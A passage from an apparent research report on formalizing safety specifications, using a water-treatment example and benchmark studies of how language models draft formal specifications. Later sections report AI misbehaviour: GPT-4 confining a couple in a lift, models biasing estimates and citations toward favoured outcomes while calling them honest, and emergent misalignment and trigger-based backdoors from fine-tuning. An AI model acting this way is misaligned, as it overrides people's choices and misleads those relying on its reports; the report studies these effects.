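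Draft B accepts far worse, such as one day at 1,096 mg/L and 364 days at 1.0, which average exactly 4.0. It also accepts a year without chlorine, and a controller trained to cut costs would find that option quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in which a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimizes the stand-in.

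Draft C looks the most careful, but its warning covers only a switch between disinfectants, so a supplier could raise the dose sharply overnight without notifying anyone. In a letter, Villforth (1988), then at the US Food and Drug Administration, advised arranging for dialysis facilities to be notified of any expected change in chlorine. The Maryland Department of Health's *Water Notice* describes how vulnerable these facilities are when a supplier raises the dose sharply.

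Draft C's ban on supply cuts is worse. After a solvent spill, the only way to satisfy the draft is to keep sending the town polluted water with the right amount of chlorine. A proof that the system meets the draft would guarantee that it never closes the valve. The ban has a sensible origin, since a town without water can't put out fires. Federal rules require a plant that doesn't filter its water to have either backup equipment or an automatic shut-off, but they don't allow the shut-off if the state finds that it would interfere with fire protection.

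Translating the whole federal rule into logic would repair some of these faults, but the rule leaves the difficult points to officials, with phrases such as "necessary" and "if the State determines". Officials can interpret these words when a main breaks, but a formula must either include the interpretation in advance or use a variable that is true when a named official has approved an exception. Such a variable leaves the judgement to a person, as long as someone can be reached at any hour.

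### The set picture

Each trajectory is a behaviour that a draft accepts or rejects. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's intent as a set of programs, U. For the water plant, U instead contains the behaviours that the townspeople would accept on reflection, the set called I in the earlier inclusion. ⟦s⟧ denotes the behaviours that a draft s accepts.

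- The draft is sound if U ⊆ ⟦s⟧, so that it accepts every acceptable behaviour.
- It is complete if ⟦s⟧ ⊆ U, so that it rejects every unacceptable one.
- It is faithful if both hold and the sets are equal.

Some researchers swap the terms "soundness" and "completeness". Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if everything it accepts is intended, which is the definition of completeness in this report.

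An unsound draft can cause harm. Draft A rejects the extra chlorine after a broken main, so people may fall ill. The dangerous region is ⟦s⟧ \ U, the behaviours that the draft accepts but people would reject. A system can do anything in this region and still be certified. The region includes two days of dry taps for Draft A and a year without disinfection for Draft B.

Adding a clause can never enlarge the dangerous region, because a behaviour must then satisfy the new clause as well as the old ones. Draft C's region is therefore smaller than Draft A's. But after the spill, a system that obeys Draft A can still close the valve, while one that obeys Draft C cannot avoid the region. A reviewer who keeps adding prohibitions may be removing the system's safe options.

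Councilman and colleagues expect this kind of gap even from a good description, because people leave out details. One of their examples is "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. This could mean copying from the controlling machine to the remote one, the reverse, or from one place to another on the remote machine. The researchers meant the last of these, but all six language models they asked wrote code that sent the file from the controlling machine. The researchers suspect that the models followed the default of Ansible's copy module. The models' agreement was therefore no evidence of what the user meant. Several drafting models might similarly all choose 4.0 at every moment, because that number appears in many documents and the averaging rule in fewer.

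### Why a proof about the system cannot show that the region is empty

In these terms, a proof about the water plant places the system's behaviours inside ⟦s⟧, but not inside U.

Suppose two towns buy the same water treatment plant, with the same AI system, world model and specification (Draft A). In one town, people use the water only for drinking and washing. In the other, a man does dialysis at home, and his filters depend on which disinfectant the plant uses. Switching to chloramines without warning is acceptable in the first town but not in the second. The verifier receives the same input from both, so it must return the same answer. No procedure that uses only these three inputs can distinguish the towns, however much computing power it has.

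Someone could write the second town's intent as another formula, u, and try to prove that everything Draft A accepts also satisfies u. The proof would fail, but usefully, because it would produce the unannounced switch as a counterexample. But somebody also drafted u, so the same question applies to it. For software, *Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and proposes measuring a specification's quality indirectly, through tests and short exchanges with the user.

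A solver can still check whether two drafts are equivalent. Dai and colleagues have a model write the same requirement in two artificial languages, designed so that a formula in one cannot simply be relabelled into the other. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This catches many slips, but not a misreading that the model repeats in both versions.

Checking a draft against good behaviour doesn't reveal the dangerous region either. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. The model's most frequent draft accepted every right answer, but it also accepted −1 for lists that do contain such a position, so only a wrong answer could expose the fault. Likewise, ten years of records from well-run water plants could show that Draft A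 is too strict, but Draft B would accept them all.

### Whether harm can ever be fully specified

A stronger claim is that every specification of harm must leave something out. Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued for it in January 2025 with information theory. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, starts from O, the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is harmful. If half of all situations are harmful, the entropy is one bit. The mutual information I(O; s) is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the verdict of the specification s. Young's theorem states that

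I(O; s) < H(O)

for any specification whose ground truth lies outside it. The proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external to the specification, O contains information that the specification lacks. Perfect capture would mean that the specification fully determines O, which contradicts the first step.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Something outside a text can still match it completely. Suppose the council votes that harm means chlorine above 4.0 mg/L and nothing else. The council makes that decision outside the draft, but a draft with the rule c ≤ 4.0 classifies every situation as the council does, so I(O; s) = H(O). Information theory guarantees only that I(O; s) ≤ H(O), which allows perfect capture.

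Even if the strict inequality held, it would show only that no draft is faithful, not that the dangerous region contains anything. If 20 of 100 equally likely situations are harmful, H(O) is about 0.72 bits. A cautious draft that rejects all 20 harmful situations and 30 harmless ones supplies about 0.24 bits, a third of the total, and accepts nothing harmful. Another draft that rejects 19 of the harmful situations and no harmless ones supplies about 0.64 bits, or 89%, but accepts one harmful situation.

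Young proposes the ratio I(O; s) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned system. The measure ranks the draft that lets harm through far above the one that doesn't. A draft that got every situation backwards would score the maximum of 1, because reversing its verdicts would give the correct ones.

Young has a better point about disagreement, which doesn't depend on the theorem. If people attach different meanings to "harm", there is no single O for a draft to capture. In one of his examples, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and people who agree on all the medical facts may disagree about which choice does less harm. He also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, and concedes that critics could challenge the proof's assumptions about external reference.

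His practical conclusion, that systems should operate safely under incomplete specifications, fits guaranteed safe AI fairly well. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, like the draft that rejected 30 harmless situations. Such conditions work best where refusing to act hurts nobody. A water plant has no equivalent to a chatbot declining a question, since closing the valve, leaving it open, adding chlorine and adding none can each make people ill.

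### A formal definition of harm

A formal definition of harm could account for the reasons that the three drafts leave out. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, with its default and its better alternative, follows work by Sander Beckers and colleagues. To apply it, a drafter needs a model of what causes what, a score for how good each outcome is for a person, and a score for the default.

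A drafter might score a resident's outcome as 10 for good water, 8 for ten days of unpleasant water at 5.0 mg/L of chlorine, and 2 for an infection, with a default of 9. When a pump sticks open, the resident gets 8 but would have got 10 with a working pump, so the fault harms the resident. When the plant raises the dose after a main breaks, the resident also gets 8, but the alternative was an infection, so the extra chlorine harms nobody. The definition treats the two cases differently even though their chlorine readings are identical. The default also distinguishes harming people from failing to do them a favour. If a plant could make good water taste slightly better but doesn't, everyone still scores above 9, so nobody is harmed.

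The drafter's judgement now goes into choosing the inputs. If delivering bottled water to every house counts as an alternative and scores 9.5, then raising the dose does harm the resident, so someone has to decide whether a town could reasonably make those deliveries. If the default is 7 instead of 9, the stuck pump harms nobody. The scores for a dialysis patient would be quite different, and a draft for a whole town also has to weigh harm to that patient against everyone else's convenience.

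The default is probably the easiest of these to get wrong without anyone noticing. A drafting model might reasonably set it at 95% of last year's score, to allow for dry summers and old pipes. The water's score could then fall 5% every year without ever meeting the definition of harm, and after ten years it would be about 60% of what it was at the start.

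## Measuring how faithfully models formalize requirements

Experiments on how well models draft specifications mostly use short programs, because people can usually agree on what a short program should do. Even then, a requirement can have two readings. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4 because 2 appears twice.

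If the second user is asking, a faithful draft accepts only the result 1, 3, 4 for this list. The set U of acceptable behaviours exists only in the user's head, so researchers scoring many drafts have to compare them with a substitute.

| Substitute for intent | How the score works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference specification | An expert writes a specification, and the draft should agree with it | The expert's own mistakes, and other reasonable readings |
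| Proof of equivalence | A prover must show that the draft and the reference accept exactly the same behaviours | Whether a failed proof is the fault of the draft or of the prover |
| Tests | The draft must accept known correct results, such as 1, 3, 4 | Drafts that are too permissive, since a draft that accepts everything passes |
| Planted bugs | Someone changes a correct result into a wrong one, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, and the draft must reject it | Mistakes that nobody thought of planting |
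| Translation back into words | A model describes the draft in English, and a model compares this with the request | Details that the description leaves out, and misreadings that the model makes both times |

### Matching an expert's specification

*CLEVER* (2025) contains 161 short programming problems, each with an expert-written specification that is hidden from the model. The model reads an English description, writes its own specification in Lean (a programming language with a built-in proof checker), and proves that this specification is equivalent to the hidden one. It then writes the program and proves that the program satisfies the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps for more than one problem, and the best result for the specification steps alone was three problems.

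Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents, which are models that can use tools and correct their own work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best completed 59 of the 161 problems.

Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 expert specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had a second reasonable reading that the expert hadn't chosen. An agent that drafts the right specification for such a problem cannot prove it equivalent to the reference, so it fails. A bad draft can also pass if it and the reference are both self-contradictory, because neither accepts anything and they are therefore equivalent.

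Under a looser standard, a draft only has to be a reasonable reading of the description. By that standard, Claude produced a valid specification for 98.8% of the problems, GPT-5.4 for 93.2% and Kimi for 87.0%. A problem counted if any of the agent's attempts succeeded. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the agents judged which drafts were valid and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work.

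The researchers also asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of the 105 problems where its previous attempt had not matched the reference. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched, covering 11 problems. Listing the possible readings of a requirement doesn't guarantee that the list will include the one an expert chose.

*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, also compares drafts with a reference but doesn't require a proof. A model first tries to prove that the draft and the reference agree, and tests are used if the attempt is inconclusive. In trials with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the provers failed to reach a verdict too often to be a reliable measure. The stronger agents in a preliminary experiment by Sosso and colleagues also found errors in VERINA's specifications and programs.

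### Tests and planted bugs

Tests check a draft specification without needing one from an expert, and planted bugs reveal drafts that accept too much. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result whatever the lists contain. An automated check that replaced correct results with wrong ones exposed the fault. The same method found three other specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two with copying errors.

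Planted bugs are usually small changes to a program, and real bugs can be harder to catch. *Intent Formalization* also reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Models wrote postconditions, statements that must be true when a function finishes, and these caught about one bug in eight. Daikon, an established tool that infers such conditions from a program's runs, had missed some of those bugs. The models were of GPT-4's generation or older, so newer ones may catch more.

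In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined tests and planted bugs on a larger scale. They gave six models 164 programming problems, each with a description and a correct program, and asked for specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant. A draft had to accept about 756 correct results per problem on average and reject ten wrong ones, which they produced by making small changes to the correct program. Because many Rocq specifications cannot be run, a model had to prove that the draft accepted each correct result.

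Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 drafts that passed, or 28.05%. GPT-5 reached 15.24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 14.63%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 1.22%. The specifications that the researchers wrote by hand and reviewed carefully did only slightly better than Gemini's drafts, with 50, or 30.49%, passing the test for correct results with the same prover. The prover may therefore have caused most of the failures in both groups.

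For all six models, every draft that passed the tests for correct results also passed the planted-bug tests. Yang and colleagues credit the diverse test suite and the simplicity of the programs. The tests for correct results can't explain this, because a draft that accepts everything would pass them all. The programs' simplicity may explain it, but the planted-bug check was also lenient, because the researchers asked for a proof only if a model first judged that the draft accepted the wrong result.

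### Translating a draft back into words

Translating a formula back into words requires neither a reference nor tests, so it could in principle work for a requirement about a household robot. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses this method in a tool called Monty. For each sentence about a piece of Java code, a model drafts several candidate formulas. A model then describes each formula in English, and a model given a separate prompt compares the description with the original sentence clause by clause, in both directions. Monty averages eight of these comparisons and discards candidates that score below 0.6. It also runs the code on automatically generated inputs to check whether the formula holds.

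According to the sentence in one example, after someone inserts an element at a valid position in a list, the list holds that element there. One candidate left out insertion at the end of the list. The comparison detected this omission and gave the candidate 0.525. Another candidate crashed whenever the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object", but got a perfect score because its English description sounded right.

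Across all the data, a correct draft got a higher back-translation score than an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so back-translation is a weak check by itself. Asking a model directly whether the formula matched the sentence did only slightly worse, at 62%.

The complete tool, Monty, did better, partly because it returns nothing when no candidate scores high enough. On the main set of 416 sentences, 75.0% of the first drafts by Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, matched the reference. Using the same model, Monty was right 91.6% of the time when it returned an answer. A person who relies on such a tool would see fewer wrong drafts but would have to produce the missing ones another way.

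Liu and colleagues also tested 66 sentences that stated something false about the code, which the models had to formalize as written. GPT-oss, a larger model, got 54.5% of these right in its first drafts, compared with 85.3% on the main set. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 16.7%. The researchers suspect a bias towards assertions that look valid. A drafter with this bias might turn a safety requirement that the existing system violates into one that it already meets.

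### When the code contradicts the requirement

A model drafting a specification often sees the existing system as well as the requirement. A company that wants a specification for a robot it has already built, for example, will probably give the model the robot's controller code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when such code is wrong. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 were not. Three models received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification for Frama-C, a tool that verifies C code.

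A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. But a failure proves little, since the specification may be wrong or the verifier may run out of time. The researchers therefore ran up to 40 test cases for each draft and compared the runs that the draft accepted with the correct results. The results for the 903 wrong programs were as follows.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
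|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draft, program fails | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Unfaithful draft, program fails anyway | 103 | 109 | 156 |
| Misled draft, program passes | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Draft too weak, program passes | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Not classifiable | 82 | 116 | 303 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 390 | 176 |

A "misled" draft follows the program's mistake instead of the requirement. For every model, misled drafts outnumbered those that were merely too weak. This is a real tendency to follow the code, although misled drafts make up only 3% to 5% of the total.

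That share may be too low. A draft counts as misled or weak only if the verifier completes a proof that the program satisfies it. If the verifier stops without finishing the proof, a draft that accepts most of the program's wrong results counts as unfaithful in the second row. This happens often on programs with nested loops, where almost no drafts count as misled. On programs without branches, where proofs are easy, 17 of GPT-5.4-mini's 72 drafts were misled. The classification is also rough, since its agreement with human readers on 150 drafts was only moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

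The results for the 500 correct programs show why a drafter tends to follow the code. Given only the program, the models wrote specifications that the verifier could prove in 22.73% of cases. The rate was 18.47% when they were also given the requirement, and 9.27% when they were given the requirement and only the function's name and inputs. One requirement defined a series of diamond-shaped figures, each formed by adding the surrounding cells to the previous figure. When GPT-5.5 could see the requirement, it drafted a step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program satisfied it. When it could see only the program, it copied the program's formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. The first draft was arguably more faithful to the requirement, but a developer who rewards successful proofs would reward the second.

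Wang and colleagues tried to counter this bias by having models first work out the requirement without seeing the code, then revise the draft using feedback from the verifier. For incorrect programs, this raised the average share of faithful drafts from 24.95% to 29.49%. GPT-5.5's drafts improved in the first round of revision but got worse in later rounds. Verifier feedback shows that the program and the draft disagree, but not which one to change.

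The same study contains some evidence on whether models misunderstand requirements or understand them but fail to formalize them. On 557 of the programs, the researchers also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language before judging whether it meets the requirement. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct programs and on wrong ones, was about 91% with HoarePrompt and at most 31% with formal drafts. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave the formal method no credit when it rejected a wrong program using an unfaithful draft or when the verifier couldn't prove that a correct program was correct. Still, GPT-5.5 evidently understood many requirements that it didn't formalize faithfully. In the terms of the earlier inclusion, the gap between the draft and the model's own understanding (D △ B) seems to have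 been larger than the gap between that understanding and people's intent (B △ I).

### Longer documents and company policies

Requirements are explicit in a contest problem, but in documents that describe real machines, someone first has to find them. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview descriptions of three settings in which machines work with or near people: a coffee delivery, a user-guided transport task, and a factory line. They had extracted 71 requirements from these descriptions by hand.

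The model missed 28 of the 71 requirements. It often left out conditions about failure, such as detecting a fault or making sure that a task ends. In the transport scenario it omitted battery charge and human fatigue, although it had captured such limits in the other two scenarios. It also added requirements that the text didn't contain, including a safe following distance for the transport robot, which many people would welcome.

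In a separate step, the model translated the researchers' own list into 72 formal queries, and 56 of them (77.8%) met the study's criteria for correctness. Of these, 25 matched the reference exactly, and a model acting as judge accepted the other 31. The judge accepted every query it saw in the factory scenario, so 77.8% may be too high. Each step started from a correct list, so errors in one step couldn't affect the next. If 61% of requirements are correct after the first step and 78% of those are translated correctly, fewer than half would reach the verifier in the right form.

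Amazon already sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that drafts formal logical rules from a company document, such as an airline's policy on changing the name on a ticket. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the system identifies the key concepts, splits the document into small units, translates each unit into logic and combines the results. Customers can edit the rules, and the service then checks a chatbot's answers against them.

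AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports an accuracy of "up to 99%" for this service. That figure measures how well the service detects correct answers from a chatbot, not how often the drafted rules match the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* further limits the figure to "unambiguous translations" into logic. If an airline requires customers to email a spelling correction within 24 hours of purchase, but the drafted rule counts from the flight's departure, the service could check every answer perfectly against the wrong rule.

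Amazon addresses such errors with testing. Since November 2025, the service has generated sample questions and answers to use as tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). If a test fails, a newer feature proposes a correction to the logic, which a person must approve. This can catch the wrong starting time if a test involves it and someone at the airline knows the right answer.

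### Whether errors shrink as models improve

Better models make fewer errors in the easier tasks. On 96 of Monty's sentences, the first draft matched the reference in 75.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-Coder, 88.5% for GPT-5.5 and 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rise from one problem to 59 on CLEVER is larger, but better models aren't the only reason. The newer agents also had more tools and weren't bound by the original 600-second limit.

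The largest gains are in writing valid formal language. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax for 80.5% of Wang and colleagues' wrong programs, compared with 54.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. It also let through fewer wrong programs, 33 compared with 83. But 26.0% of its drafts were demonstrably faithful, barely more than GPT-5.4-mini's 24.6%.

GPT-5.5, the stronger model, may still be much better than this suggests. The researchers' method couldn't classify 303 of its drafts because they used more complicated definitions. If every unclassified draft were faithful, GPT-5.5's faithful share would be 60% and GPT-5.4-mini's would be 34%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fast faithfulness improves. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered every score.

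As models make fewer writing errors, differences of interpretation account for a larger share of the remaining mismatches. Sosso and colleagues gave Claude extra guidance on writing specifications, along with example results. The number of specifications that Claude itself judged faulty fell from 10 to 2. But the number that differed from the reference because of another reasonable reading rose from 22 to 31, and slightly fewer specifications matched the reference.

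Performance can also drop sharply outside familiar domains. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers, describes a method for translating English into temporal logic that scored 94.4% on public datasets. In another domain it scored only 27%, until interactive changes to the prompts raised this to 78%. The survey also mentions an older tool, not based on today's large models, that correctly formalized 71% of 222 requirements at Bosch, the car-parts maker. Because the studies used different tasks and scores, these percentages can't be compared directly or used to show a trend.

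### What a known answer leaves out

Nearly all of these tasks have an answer known in advance. The contest problems have unusually detailed requirements, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model wrote most of Monty's English sentences by describing the reference formula, so the formula came before the requirement. A model can do well on such tasks by understanding what the words mean, without deciding how much discomfort justifies cleaner water or whether a robot may restrain a confused grandfather.

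Amazon sets a similar limit for its own product, writing in AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment". Drafters of safety specifications can't always avoid such decisions.

When a description allows more than one reading, the strictness of a model's draft is the closest thing to a judgement in this evidence. In Sosso and colleagues' first run, Claude's alternative readings were stricter than the reference in 15 cases and looser in one. Kimi's were stricter in 22 and looser in 7, while GPT-5.4's were stricter in 4 and looser in 12. A typical difference is whether the specification constrains what a program does with invalid input. The counts are small and come from a single run, but the models had the same descriptions and instructions,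 so the differences between them probably come from the models and their tools.

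## Testing whether a model's own values show up in its drafts

The differences in strictness between Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.4 could come from the models' values, skills, training data or tools. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different values and have each copy formalize the same value-laden requirement. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies compare finished models that formalized the same laws or applied the same written rules. Others gave a model a little extra training and found effects far from the training topic.

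### Nine models formalize the same laws

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, came closest to the missing experiment. They gave nine language models ten provisions of EU law, such as the right to have personal data erased. For each provision, each model wrote a decision tree to determine whether the provision applies to a given case. The trees are logical formulas, so once a model has matched the parts of two trees that stand for the same legal concept, a solver can find every case on which the trees disagree.

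A made-up rule on keeping personal data illustrates the method. Let b mean that there is a legal basis for keeping the data, p that the retention period has expired, and e that the person has asked for erasure. The rule is unclear about whether the data must be deleted when either p or e is true, or only when both are. One draft permits keeping the data if b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e), and the other if b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The solver finds that the drafts give different results whenever b is true and exactly one of p and e is true. A model then turns this into a story that a lawyer can judge, about a hospital whose retention period ended last month and a patient who never asked for erasure.

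In the real experiment, 304 pairs of drafts had enough in common to compare, and only about half of those pairs were equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drafts differed from the other models' drafts in 71% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.5's differed in 32%. Drafts with similar structures could still disagree on many cases.

One of the disagreements between the drafts was over a question on which people's values clearly differ. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The test case was a system sold to police forces for sorting people by race. The system is illegal under the drafts by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but allowed under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The first group exempted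 police use only if the data was lawfully acquired, while the second treated police use as a separate exception. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read this clause differently.

The split doesn't show that the models' values determined their drafts. Nobody asked the models separately what they thought of such systems, and each model wrote only one draft per provision, so a second draft might have gone the other way. Three of these models also appeared in the experiment by Sosso and colleagues, where Claude and Kimi leaned strict and GPT-5.4 leaned loose, as they did here. But if each model were equally likely to lean either way, all three would match by chance one time in eight.

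Another case that goes against the pattern involved a gym contract that capped liability for injuries at €500. Claude's draft counted the clause as unfair, but Kimi's did not. Vernie and Grabmair traced this to a logical error in Kimi's draft, which required two conditions to hold together where either should have been enough. Someone who saw only the verdicts could have mistaken this error for a bias toward business.

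Generated code provides more direct evidence that social bias can enter a formula. In the 2026 study *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, researchers asked ChatGPT to write functions that score people's credit risk. Many of the functions treated applicants differently by age, sex or marital status. When the model could choose which attributes to use, the bias by sex fell sharply but some bias remained.

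Such a function is about as short and easy to inspect as a clause in a specification. However, the request listed the sensitive attributes as inputs, so the model may have used them partly because they were supplied. *FairCoder* (2025), which tests models on scoring functions for hiring, college admission and medical treatment, also lists sensitive attributes in the request. A drafting model receives a similar list when someone gives it the variables of a world model. If "age" is among the household robot's variables, a clause about age becomes more likely, whatever the model's values.

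### How models fill gaps in written rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that written rules leave open. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus graded, on a scale from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value.

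In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most models diverged substantially. Some of these differences were between developers. Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often, OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same developer also differed from each other.

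These numbers don't measure the share of requirements that models would formalize differently, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict and the models wrote free text, which can vary in tone and caveats. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

A smaller part of the study is closer to drafting because it tested how models interpret rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's full Model Spec and judged whether the same 5,000 answers complied with it. Claude found problems in 48.1% of the answers, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini in 36.5%. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and agreement among all three was moderate (kappa = 0.42).

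One of the disputed answers was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's document requires factual accuracy. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it because of what was missing. A drafter turning "be accurate" into a formal rule would have to decide whether omissions count as inaccuracies, and that decision would apply to every future case.

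He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) begin *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* with a case like the household robot's locked door. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A previous passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift. It released them only after hearing that some time had passed, on the grounds that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

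In the main experiment, five open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged whether answers in real chats complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. This measure makes disagreement look large because one differing verdict out of five is enough to break unanimity. If each judge differed from the others at random in 13% of cases, about half of the verdicts would not be unanimous.

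All five models also tended to read the rules broadly, which random straying can't explain. A broad reading of "minimize harm" might cover damage to someone's feelings or reputation, while a narrow one would cover only physical injury. The tendency varied by rule. Most of the models read a rule against offending non-western cultures narrowly, but one about existential risks to humanity broadly.

This finding probably carries over to drafting better than the study's others, because a formula has to settle how broadly a rule applies. It is less clear whether the finding reflects the model's values. A habit of reading rules broadly could come from the style of the training data, and it would make a robot's specification stricter about both insults and bruises.

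### When a value favours one answer

A drafter could interpret rules in its own way and still be neutral about who benefits. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether models stay neutral when they have a preference about the outcome. In one task, models estimated quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate number and mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts swapped the two causes.

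The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side in about 90% of answers, and GPT-5.6 in about 58%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 54 million spots, then 48 million, then 41 million, and finally answered 36 million, just under the 40 million limit. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

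Specifications contain many numbers like this, such as the 60 days in the water plant's warning clause. If a requirement also mentions that a longer window would save the town money, or that a shorter one would protect patients, the drafter's guess might shift. A reviewer would see a plausible number and a plausible reason, and the drafter's written explanation might not reveal the influence, since Claude explicitly denied any in many of the biased runs.

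Another test looked at which research a model chose to cite. Users considering a job offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters more than pay and leadership. Claude Fable 5 often cited a paper that argues people can reshape dull jobs into more meaningful ones. The paper appeared in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Similarly, every clause in a specification may be reasonable by itself while the choice of clauses favours one side.

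The results can't be used to rank developers. Betley and colleagues designed most of the tests on Claude models, which makes Claude look worse by comparison, and a model that doesn't care about donations would appear neutral in the giraffe test. They also describe many of the biases as small, and no model in the study wrote a formula. The giraffe task still resembles drafting in that the user asked for a single, accurate figure.

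### Broad effects of narrow training

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of a model's values, because finished models differ in too many other ways. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, lets researchers compare the same model before and after.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could also become broadly misaligned in its answers to questions about power, harm or social issues, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up work that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The affected models could still refuse plainly harmful requests, so a quick safety check might miss the change.

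Even harmless training data can change how a model behaves in other contexts. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. On other topics, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model to act like the good Terminator of the film sequels, and it turned malicious when told that the year was 1984, when the original film is set.

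A drafting model could pick up values from the documents used to fine-tune it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its old procedures to teach it the house style. If the model also learns outdated attitudes, its draft about consent to surgery might give a husband a say over his wife's operation. A reviewer would probably notice that clause but might miss less obvious assumptions about who can decide for themselves.

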